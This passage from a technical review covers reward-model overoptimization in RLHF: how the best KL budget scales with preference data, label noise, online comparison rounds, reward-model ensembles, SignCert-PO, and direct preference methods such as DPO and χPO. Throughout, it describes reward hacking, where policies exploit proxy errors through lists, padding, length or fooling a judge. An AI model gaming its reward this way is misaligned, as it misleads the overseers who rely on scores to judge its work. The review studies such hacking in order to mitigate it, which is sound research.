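| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | exact | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With exact labels, the tests favored √log M over log M for the 1.7B and 4B proxies under both optimizers. For the 0.6B proxy, the tests did not distinguish between the two in any setting.

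This isn't surprising, because over this range of M the two functions have almost the same shape. Plotted against log M, √log M departs from a straight line by at most 4% of its total rise. The difference matters more for forecasts. With a thousand times more data than the largest set, the further rise would be 0.85 times the rise in the experiment under √log M, and 1.11 times under log M.

Increasing M here also increases the number of prompts and parameter updates. The researchers enlarged the data by adding prompts, so the smallest set covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. They trained for a single pass in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest proxy had one parameter update and the largest had 500. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that extra updates alone achieve little, but they didn't test a run as short as one update. The low end of the curve may partly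 show how an almost untrained reward model behaves.

The experiment also differs from the selection problem. Its training pairs didn't overlap, so each response appeared in just one comparison. In the selection problem, a response that wins its only comparison has an expected gold reward 0.56σ above the mean, and adding more separate pairs would not raise the gain beyond that. The proxies in the experiment kept improving, presumably because they learned features that good responses share. The selection problem has no such features to learn, because its rewards are independent. The fits are therefore good evidence that the height of the peak grows slowly, roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence that the selection problem explains this growth.

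### The height of the peak and its position

The experiment measured peak gold reward for each M but did not fit K*, and the height of the peak can change while K* stays the same. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, α = 1 and β = 0.20 give a peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats. Raising both parameters by a fifth gives a peak of 1.5, still at 6.25 nats. Optimizing against a proxy trained on more data could likewise yield more gold reward per nat without the proxy staying reliable any further from the initial policy.

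A direct test would plot K* against M, and Aouad and colleagues have most of what that requires. They scored every response with both models and plotted complete best-of-n curves for four data sizes. However, the range might be too short. For K* to grow by 6.2 nats and stay within 8.0 nats, it would have to be at most 1.8 nats (about n = 15) with 600 comparisons.

Under best-of-n, gold reward can change direction more than once as n grows, which makes its peak harder to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that any bounded gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, but this is too strong as stated. For example, suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 40th and 70th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. Average gold reward is then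 0.31 at n = 1, 0.35 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.99 at n = 500, so it turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if average gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. This condition is plausible for averages over many prompts, but a careful test would still check the whole range of n.

Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy either. They applied exponential reweighting to a fixed pool of responses from the initial policy. The pool can't contain the strange text that a policy might learn to produce after thousands of updates, and extrapolation errors should be worst on such text. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

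### Wrong labels and better pairs

People often disagree about which response is better, so real preference data contain many labels that don't match a gold model's ranking. Aouad and colleagues simulated this by drawing each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The √log M pattern still held, though the fits were somewhat looser. These errors are relatively mild because flips are most likely when the two gold scores are close and the choice matters least.

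Logarithmic growth would also reduce the effect of noise on the budget. If noise made nine out of ten labels useless, log(pM) would fall by 2.3 nats, whether the developer had ten thousand comparisons or ten million.

The theorem for noisy labels has the same upper bound, but its achievability half needs far more data. The proof relies on ranking each response by the share of comparisons it wins, and the noise averages out only as the number of comparisons per response grows. With 300,000 comparisons and a noise scale equal to σ, the proof's bound on the reward lost to ranking errors is about 30,000σ, so the theorem can guarantee only the gain from choosing between two responses.

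An older paper, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), also found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels had been flipped. But the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, which means that the gaps between their scores shrank. With a fixed λ, smaller gaps make a policy trained by reinforcement learning stop at a smaller KL, which a developer could mistake for evidence that K* had fallen.

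*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) varied the amount of preference data while keeping 25% of the labels wrong. At that noise level, some of its methods also needed a larger KL coefficient. Gold reward improved with more data, but the paper compared final scores after a fixed amount of optimization, so, like the 2026 experiment, it does not show where gold reward peaks.

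The number of comparisons is a poor measure of how useful a preference data set is. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs failed to improve on a reward model trained on a much smaller seed set. Fewer pairs can be enough if they are more informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compared the best of several responses with a randomly chosen one. When the best came from 16 responses, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs in which it came from two, but generating the responses took about twice as much computation.

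The policy's training data also matter. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained policies on a random fifth of the original training questions. Reward on the training questions rose faster, but accuracy on new questions was worse. The paper suggests that a judge's exploitable errors may be similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a policy trained on few questions can learn to fool the judge sooner than it learns to solve problems. K* could then shrink even with the same proxy, so a clean test of preference data has to hold the policy's prompts fixed.

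### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

So far, all the comparisons have come from responses written before optimization. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of retraining the proxy in rounds, each time with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, each one gains (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)], and the total is

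d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term, βd log k, is the gain from fresh data. It offsets the later decline but doesn't change the α term, so on this account new comparisons don't remove ordinary selection for noise. With α = 1 and β = 0.40, four rounds would raise gold reward at 20 nats from 1.79 to 4.27. Each round could run to its own peak, so the overall peak would lie at four times the distance d and 16 times the KL, or about 320 nats instead of 20. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant and that distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues note that it can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

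In 2025, Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each with 6,000 steps of PPO and new comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Each round added fewer comparisons than the 2022 threshold of about 2,000, but optimizing against the proxies still raised gold reward, so the threshold isn't universal. In every round, the best method trained the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted from the initial policy. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Past about 200 nats, gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth.

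Having more data explains only part of this, and the source of the comparisons evidently matters a great deal too. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions, or on an equal-sized sample drawn across all rounds, also kept gold reward positive at high KL, with no more data than the first-round proxy had. A formula that depends only on M and p can't account for that improvement, and even pooling all four rounds would add only 1.4 nats to log(pM).

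This is some of the better evidence for the proxy-reliability rationale. Wolf and colleagues also measured how much the distributions of proxy and gold rewards differed during training. The difference shrank until the policy's responses resembled those in the proxy's training data, then grew again at high KL, fastest in the first round. Proxy error seems to depend on the distance from the proxy's training data, and KL from the initial policy measures that distance well only when the initial policy generated the data.

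Improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy did badly. When data was sampled from all rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy worked better, but strongly overoptimized runs still didn't recover.

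These failures are evidence against the assumption that rounds simply add up, but they aren't a fair test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which applies to short rounds that end before much damage has occurred. Wolf and colleagues trained for the full 6,000 steps in each round, so a continuing policy could carry its overoptimization into the next one.

Developers can get part of the benefit without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model with more weight on old comparisons whose responses resemble the current policy's. This improved the final policy in summarization and chatbot experiments. Reweighting presumably helps less once the policy produces responses unlike any in the data.

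The largest recent experiment, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), updates the policy and the reward model continuously. It trained 9B policies on up to 200,000 human choices simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The method collected 64 choices at a time and favored pairs of responses on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that ordinary training reached with 200,000 choices between the initial policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion collected the ordinary way, but this extrapolates the ordinary method's curve to 5,000 times as much data as they tested.

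Fresh comparisons alone didn't prevent collapse. With earlier online methods, Asghari and colleagues saw performance drop sharply after some number of batches, even though the reward model kept learning from new responses. They removed the drop by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, which didn't make the labels more accurate. They plotted win rates against the number of choices, not KL, so their results don't locate K*. But the results suggest that the update rule causes some of the declines in trained policies, and better preference data might not move the peaks before those declines at all.

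## Experiments with reward-model ensembles

A developer who can't collect more comparisons or train a larger proxy can train several reward models on the existing data and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one scores a response too highly, the others may not. Ensembles also allow a well-controlled test of what determines the best KL budget, because researchers can change how the scores are combined while keeping the same reward models, policy and computation.

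### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Most experiments combine the scores r₁ to r_k from k reward models by one of these rules:

mean: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k

minimum: the lowest of r₁ to r_k

variance penalty: mean − w × variance of the scores

The weight w determines how much disagreement between the models lowers the combined score. The table applies each rule to some invented scores.

| Response | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
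|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Flawed, overrated by one model | 1.0, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Padded, overrated by all three | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Averaging the scores ranks the flawed response above the accurate one because one model gives the flawed response an inflated score. Taking the minimum or penalizing variance corrects this. All three rules rank the padded response first because every model gives it a similarly high score.

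The minimum only makes sense if the models' scores share a zero point. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix that point, so if one model scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum would depend on that model alone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The variance penalty's weight, w, has to change with the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

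### Five small reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples.

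The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats of KL, and took about 700 GPU hours for 1,000 prompts. With 44-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, gold reward started to fall within this range for single proxies and for the mean of five. It did not fall with the minimum or the variance penalty, so any peak in those curves lies beyond 8.4 nats.

All three rules, including the mean, used the same five reward models and the same number of samples, so computation can't explain why the peak moved. The rules differed only in how they treated responses on which the models disagreed.

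The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Coste and colleagues report gold rewards up to about 75% higher than the average for single proxies, but a percentage change in reward depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. Win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels and n = 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models beat their own members on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, ensembles won on 72% of prompts using the mean and 74% using the variance penalty.

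Under PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced the decline in gold reward but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of λ = 0.01 eliminated the decline with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, preventing the decline required λ = 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

The variance penalty seems to work by keeping the policy to outputs on which the reward models agree. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% with the penalty.

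### Whether the best KL coefficient moved

The KL coefficient λ that prevents a decline is not necessarily the one that gives the best policy, so an ensemble does not necessarily make the best λ twenty times smaller. For their main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the λ with the highest final gold reward for each method. With noisy labels, this was 0.01 for the single proxy, the minimum and the variance penalty, and 0.1 for the mean. With clean labels, it was 0.01 for all four.

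By this measure, the single proxy and the two cautious ensembles had the same best λ, while the average of five models did best with a tighter limit. With a single proxy, the policy trained at λ = 0.01 went past its peak but still finished higher than the one trained at λ = 0.2, which the penalty probably stopped well before the peak. These scores were all measured at the end of training, usually step 3,000, so the best λ also depends on how long training lasts.

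In a longer test of 10,000 steps at λ = 0.01, gold reward under the ensembles stayed stable. Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. However, a KL penalty can make a policy settle at a finite KL, and more steps then don't test the proxy any further from the initial policy.

The same λ can also lead to different KLs with different proxies. In the Gaussian model, exponential reweighting by a score with variance s² reaches a KL of s²/(2λ²). Suppose true quality and each reward model's independent noise all have variance 1. A single score then has variance 2, while the average of five has variance 1.2, so the ensemble's KL is 40% lower at the same λ. The gain in true quality is the same, because the single model's extra KL comes only from noise. A developer using the ensemble would have to cut λ by 23% to match the single model's KL, a small change compared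 with a factor of twenty.

The PPO plots can't give a value for K* in nats. Most runs stayed below 150 on the KL axis, but the researchers estimated KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is close to the true KL only when those probabilities are close to each other. If they applied the formula to whole responses, as they write it, a plotted value of 150 corresponds to a true KL of at most √300, or about 17 nats.

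The experiment supports the claim that ensembles make a loose KL limit safer. The proxy-reliability rationale predicts this when developers handle proxy error some other way. The experiment doesn't show that the best-performing λ changed under PPO.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A "pretraining ensemble" combines five reward models with different pretraining, while a "fine-tuning ensemble" combines five that share their pretraining.

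People provided the preference data for both Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, served as the gold model. The researchers trained a policy at each of several values of λ for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence. The table gives the λ with the highest gold reward, with that reward in brackets. An asterisk marks the smallest λ tried at that size. Both ensembles average their members' rewards.

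| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.1 (1.43) | 0.05 (1.50) | 0.05 (1.75) |
| Dialogue, 770M | 0.05 (1.83) | 0.025* (2.20) | 0.025* (2.29) |
| Dialogue, 3B | 0.025 (2.32) | 0.01* (2.56) | 0.01* (2.65) |
| Summaries, 220M | 0.1 (−0.40) | 0.1 (−0.39) | 0.03 (−0.34) |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.03 (1.51) | 0.03 (1.66) | 0.01* (2.04) |
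| Summaries, 3B | 0.01* (1.73) | 0.01* (2.36) | 0.01* (2.37) |

The best λ falls as reward models get larger, and it is lower for pretraining ensembles than for single models in every row except the last, where the single model was already at the smallest value tested. For summaries, fine-tuning ensembles had the same best λ as single models. The proxies that generalized better therefore worked best with looser KL limits. All runs for a given task used the same number of training steps, whatever the λ.

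In the dialogue runs with 220M reward models, the choice of proxy made a large difference when the limit was too loose. At λ = 0.025, the gold reward was −0.35 for single models, 0.04 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 1.22 for the pretraining ensemble. Even the pretraining ensemble's gold reward was about a third lower than at λ = 0.05.

The exact values are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers tried only five to seven values of λ, and some of the differences are tiny, such as the 0.006 by which λ = 0.05 beat λ = 0.1 for the 220M fine-tuning ensemble on dialogue. They also trained the gold model on the same preferences as the proxies, so the measured peaks may be at too high a KL. With a different language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, they found more cases where the win rate fell as KL grew. The true best λ may therefore be larger than the value in the table, even if it still falls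 as the proxy improves.

The pretraining ensembles also did better with best-of-n. At 3 billion parameters and n = 64, the chosen summaries' win rate against the initial policy's summaries, as measured by the gold model, was 90.0% for the pretraining ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for single models.

The rule for combining scores mattered less here than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The more cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries with smaller reward models. Caution may help mainly when the individual models are poor, which would also fit the results with 44-million-parameter proxies and 25% wrong labels.

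### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles work only if their members' mistakes differ. Eisenstein and colleagues examined policies trained with 770M reward models and found several behaviors that pretraining ensembles did not prevent. About 8% of dialogue responses in the preference data were in list format. The share rose to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble, and also after training against three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a separate task, where the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because saying less is an easy way to avoid errors.

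The lists appeared in runs with λ = 0.05, twice the coefficient that gave the ensemble its highest gold reward. Either the gold model also scored lists too highly, or other improvements outweighed them. In either case, a developer would not have noticed this tendency from the disagreement among the ensemble's members or from the peak in measured gold reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty in borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can make the same extrapolation errors. Under the proxy-reliability rationale, responses far from the training data are the reason to limit KL.

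Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive how much a shared error weakens an ensemble. Suppose each of k models has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k],

while the average variance among their scores is σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k, provided that the models have no differing offsets for each prompt. For five models and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

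| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Equivalent number of independent models | Average variance among the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

A variance penalty is weakest against errors that all the models share, because the models don't disagree about them, and averaging doesn't remove these errors either. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify them. If every model adds a point for lists, the scores are the same whether lists are better or all the models overrate them. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as human judgements of the optimized policy's responses. A KL limit doesn't provide that information, but it restricts how far a policy can exploit the error even when the scores don't reveal it.

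Their bound for best-of-n shows how much an ensemble might increase the KL budget. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error, ignoring any constant offset. Suppose a developer accepts the bound for one reward model at n = 100 (3.6 nats). Five models with ρ = 0.5 reach the same bound at about n = 2,150 (6.7 nats), and an unlimited number of such models would reach it at n = 10,000 (8.2 nats). Five models with independent errors would reach it at n = 10 billion. These numbers are budgets for a tolerated amount of error, not estimates of K*.

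Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Under assumptions they call mild, averaging n reward models brings the optimized policy's reward towards what a perfect proxy would achieve. The gap shrinks as 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble would halve it. This can't apply to a flaw that every model shares, because the average keeps that flaw however many models are added. They also show that the gap between perfect and imperfect proxies grows as λ falls, so a shared error matters more under a looser KL limit.

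### Cheaper ensembles and less favorable results

A full ensemble multiplies the computation and memory needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduced both by giving one 1.3B reward model three output layers, or heads. It used the lowest of the three scores. The three-headed model largely prevented the decline in gold reward that occurred with a single head. It reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But the heads share all their earlier layers, so they are likely to share more errors than separately pretrained models.

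Another method averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. Wolf and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the compute an ensemble needs for inference during training. However, the averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between models to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the published work on weight averaging covered only models with the same pretraining.

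Later comparisons have been less favorable to ensembles. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7B policy against proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8B gold model. The policy still overoptimized against ensembles of four reward models, whether the ensemble used the minimum score or a variance penalty.

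*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single proxy with an ensemble of three smaller reward models and a penalty for their disagreement. In summarization with a 1B policy, the ensemble's final win rate against human-written summaries was 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for the single proxy and 15.7% before reinforcement learning. Replacing the three 410M reward models with 1B models didn't help; the win rate was 5.9%.

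The ensemble lost to the single proxy in all four of their summarization settings, by 7 to 26 points. It won in both settings that used AlpacaFarm, the instruction data in Coste and colleagues' experiments, but only because it ended near the initial policy's win rate while the single proxy fell below it. Most of the ensemble results come from one run each, and all are scores at the end of training, so we can't tell where the ensemble peaked. Even so, these results make it hard to claim that penalizing disagreement works in general.

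### Penalties aimed at unreliable responses

If KL needs a limit because the proxy becomes unreliable, lowering unreliable scores should make that limit less necessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO did much better with a KL penalty than without one when it optimized an ordinary proxy, but did better without the penalty after the proxy was fine-tuned to be pessimistic. Saving computation would have been equally valuable with either proxy, so the reversal favors the view that KL needs a limit because of proxy unreliability. The comparison covers only two settings, so it doesn't locate the best KL budget.

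Dai and colleagues tried to identify unfamiliar responses directly. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy chooses a token to which this model gives almost no probability in that context, training assigns the choice the lowest possible value. Other choices keep their usual values.

This criterion separated reliable scores from unreliable ones. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only familiar tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar tokens became much more common as ordinary training began to overoptimize, but they stayed rare with the new method. Gold reward under the new method also kept rising at larger KLs than PPO with a KL penalty could reach without a decline. Handling unfamiliar responses differently therefore moved the peak in gold reward to a larger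 KL, with the same proxy and initial policy.

The method has been less dependable elsewhere. In Ono and colleagues' own implementation, it had the highest win rate (78.3%) of any method for summaries by a 1.5B policy, but it ended below the initial policy in both AlpacaFarm settings.

Ono and colleagues address a more specific proxy error, one that flips the sign of a response's advantage. Their training algorithm samples eight responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, so a flipped sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

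They measure how easily this could happen. The reward model's final layer computes a weighted sum of a response's features, h. Changing the weights by a vector δ changes the advantage by δ · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold. With ε = 0.1, a response with Δ = 0.5 keeps 80% of its advantage and one with Δ = 0.2 keeps half. At Δ = 0.05 the advantage changes sign. The method needs only one reward model, and each training step took about as long as with the standard algorithm.

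For summaries by a 1B policy, the final win rate was 60.0% with SignCert-PO and 21.0% with the standard algorithm. Most of this difference came from continuing standard training past its peak. With the standard algorithm, gold reward peaked near a measured KL of 100, and the best win rate during training was 55.8%. Stopping at the best win rate would have recovered about 35 of the 39 points, but developers without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop.

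Ono and colleagues ran the standard algorithm with a range of KL coefficients λ to see whether a stronger penalty could close the remaining gap. Larger values of λ kept the policy closer to its starting point, but none reached SignCert-PO's highest gold reward. They argue that the KL penalty controls how far the policy moves, while their method controls which directions it moves in.

The exact solution of the penalized problem supports this argument. For a fixed proxy, changing λ moves the ideal policy along a single path, and only a change in the rewards can move it off that path. Handling proxy error better may therefore increase gold reward at the same KL or even a smaller one, as SignCert-PO did, rather than allow a larger budget. This weakens the prediction that K* always grows when the proxy improves.

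SignCert-PO's advantage shrank as the proxy's training data grew, and eventually reversed. With 2.3 million comparisons, the standard algorithm won 64% of the time and SignCert-PO won at most 56%, in single runs. Ono and colleagues observed that the proxies trained on this much data overfit.

SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty. At λ = 0.001, gold reward collapsed with both algorithms, while at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better. One likely reason is that Δ measures how large a change in the reward model it would take to reverse its judgement, not whether the judgement is correct. If the reward model gives lists a large undeserved bonus, Δ can be large, and SignCert-PO will leave most of the bonus in place.

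## Experiments with direct preference methods

In nearly every experiment so far, researchers trained a reward model and then optimized a policy against it. Direct preference methods train the policy directly on the preference pairs, which is simpler and takes less computation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), SLiC-HF was the first modern method of this kind, but direct preference optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, was the one that caught on. Developers used DPO or a variant to train models including Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. Policies trained this way still overoptimize, even though developers have no separate proxy to improve.

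### How a policy becomes its own reward model

DPO uses the reweighting formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, which researchers call its implicit reward. The troublesome Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Let y₁ be the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one, and

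Δ = log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)].

The policy's implied probability that y₁ wins is σ(λΔ), and the usual reward-model loss becomes

DPO: −log σ(λΔ).

Training needs only the probabilities of two given responses, so the policy doesn't have to generate any. In the loss, λ sets how much reward a change in log-probability represents, rather than multiplying a measured KL. If labellers choose y₁ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward, a perfect fit has Δ = 10 at λ = 0.1 and Δ = 2 at λ = 0.5.

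Most datasets have only one label per pair, though, and then the DPO loss keeps falling however large Δ gets. Two other methods replace the loss:

IPO: (λΔ − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − λΔ)

IPO pulls Δ towards 1/λ from both sides. SLiC stops pushing once Δ reaches 1/λ, but doesn't pull it back.

### Win rates that rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried all three methods with seven values of λ, making one pass through 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the dataset's summaries, and they used the win rate in place of gold reward.

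Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. Runs with loose KL limits reached their highest win rates after a quarter of the data. With further training, their KL kept growing and their win rates dropped. Every full run at a given model size processed the same pairs, so differences in compute can't explain why the loosest runs ended up worse.

The 1B model began to decline almost immediately and reached much larger KLs than the bigger models at the same λ. IPO reached smaller KLs than DPO and SLiC and declined less, hardly at all with the 6.9B model. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained Gemma 2 2B on dialogue with DPO and SLiC. They also tried a length correction on the 2.8B model, which changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

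The 2022 reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β log d) with d = √KL, fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the 2022 best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The latter's good fit is therefore little evidence that DPO shares a mechanism with reinforcement learning.

### What the loss leaves open

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that appear in no preference pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with an initial probability of one third. The data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this, and so does one that gives them 0.5% each and the unseen third response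 99%. Changing λ does not break this tie, whereas an ordinary KL penalty would favor the first policy (0.41 nats against 1.04).

The implicit reward makes the problem worse. If training happens to make an unseen response ten times as likely, its implicit reward rises by 2.3λ relative to a response whose probability stayed the same, even though no labeller has compared the two. In a small simulated decision task with one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

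Direct preference training often makes the preferred responses less likely, as well as the rejected ones. This isn't necessarily a bad sign. Developers usually train the initial policy on the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from that policy lowers the average log-probability of those responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first improved as this log-probability fell, then declined as it fell further.

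Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why λ restrains the policy so poorly once it has moved. For small λΔ, the DPO loss is approximately

log 2 − λΔ/2 + λ²Δ²/8.

The second term favors the preferred response, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves from the initial policy. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would push in the same direction as a KL penalty. With a fixed set of pairs from the initial policy, the directions match only while the current policy is similar to the initial one. In an example with four responses, the directions of the squared term and the KL penalty diverged quickly as λ became small, and were sometimes opposed.

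Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, π/π₀, up to a cap. If training has halved each response's probability, the pair counts a quarter as much. This approximates training on the current policy's own responses without sampling them. The weighting reduced overoptimization most when λ was small, which suggests that part of the decline comes from a poor approximation to the KL penalty, not only from poor preference data.

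### One network as proxy and optimizer

The later decline of the larger Pythia models can't be attributed to proxy quality alone, because the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model. A larger network should learn a better implicit reward, which would fit the proxy-reliability rationale. But going from 1B to 6.9B also changes the initial summaries and how far a given number of training steps moves the policy. The 2022 experiments used separate reward models, so researchers could enlarge the proxy without changing the policy.

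Overoptimization in DPO may also have a different mechanism than in reinforcement learning, because DPO never scores new responses during training. Unseen responses gain probability because the loss does not keep their probability low, so a DPO policy could get worse even if its implicit reward ranked every training pair correctly. The implicit reward is still an unreliable proxy away from the data, but fitting the same pairs more accurately might not help.

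### χ² preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty to prevent overoptimization. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π₀ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. This amounts to penalizing the χ² divergence as well as KL. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times likelier than under the reference policy. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is roughly 11 times, ignoring constants.

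One of their examples has a safe response with a gold reward of 0.5 and an initial probability of 50%. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons. One is excellent, with a gold reward of 1, and the other is bad, with a gold reward of 0, as are all the remaining responses. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, and the fitted reward may then score the bad one as if it were the excellent one. If so, DPO at λ = 0.05 would give the bad response 96% of the probability, and average gold reward would fall from 0.25 to 0.02. χPO with the same λ and fitted reward would give it only 0.5%, and average gold reward would rise to 0.50. DPO reaches about 0.47 with λ near 0.15, so much of χPO's advantage here is that a small λ does less damage.

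The experiment had similar results. Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained a 1B Pythia model on the same summarization task, with GPT-4o as judge and three runs per setting.

| λ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
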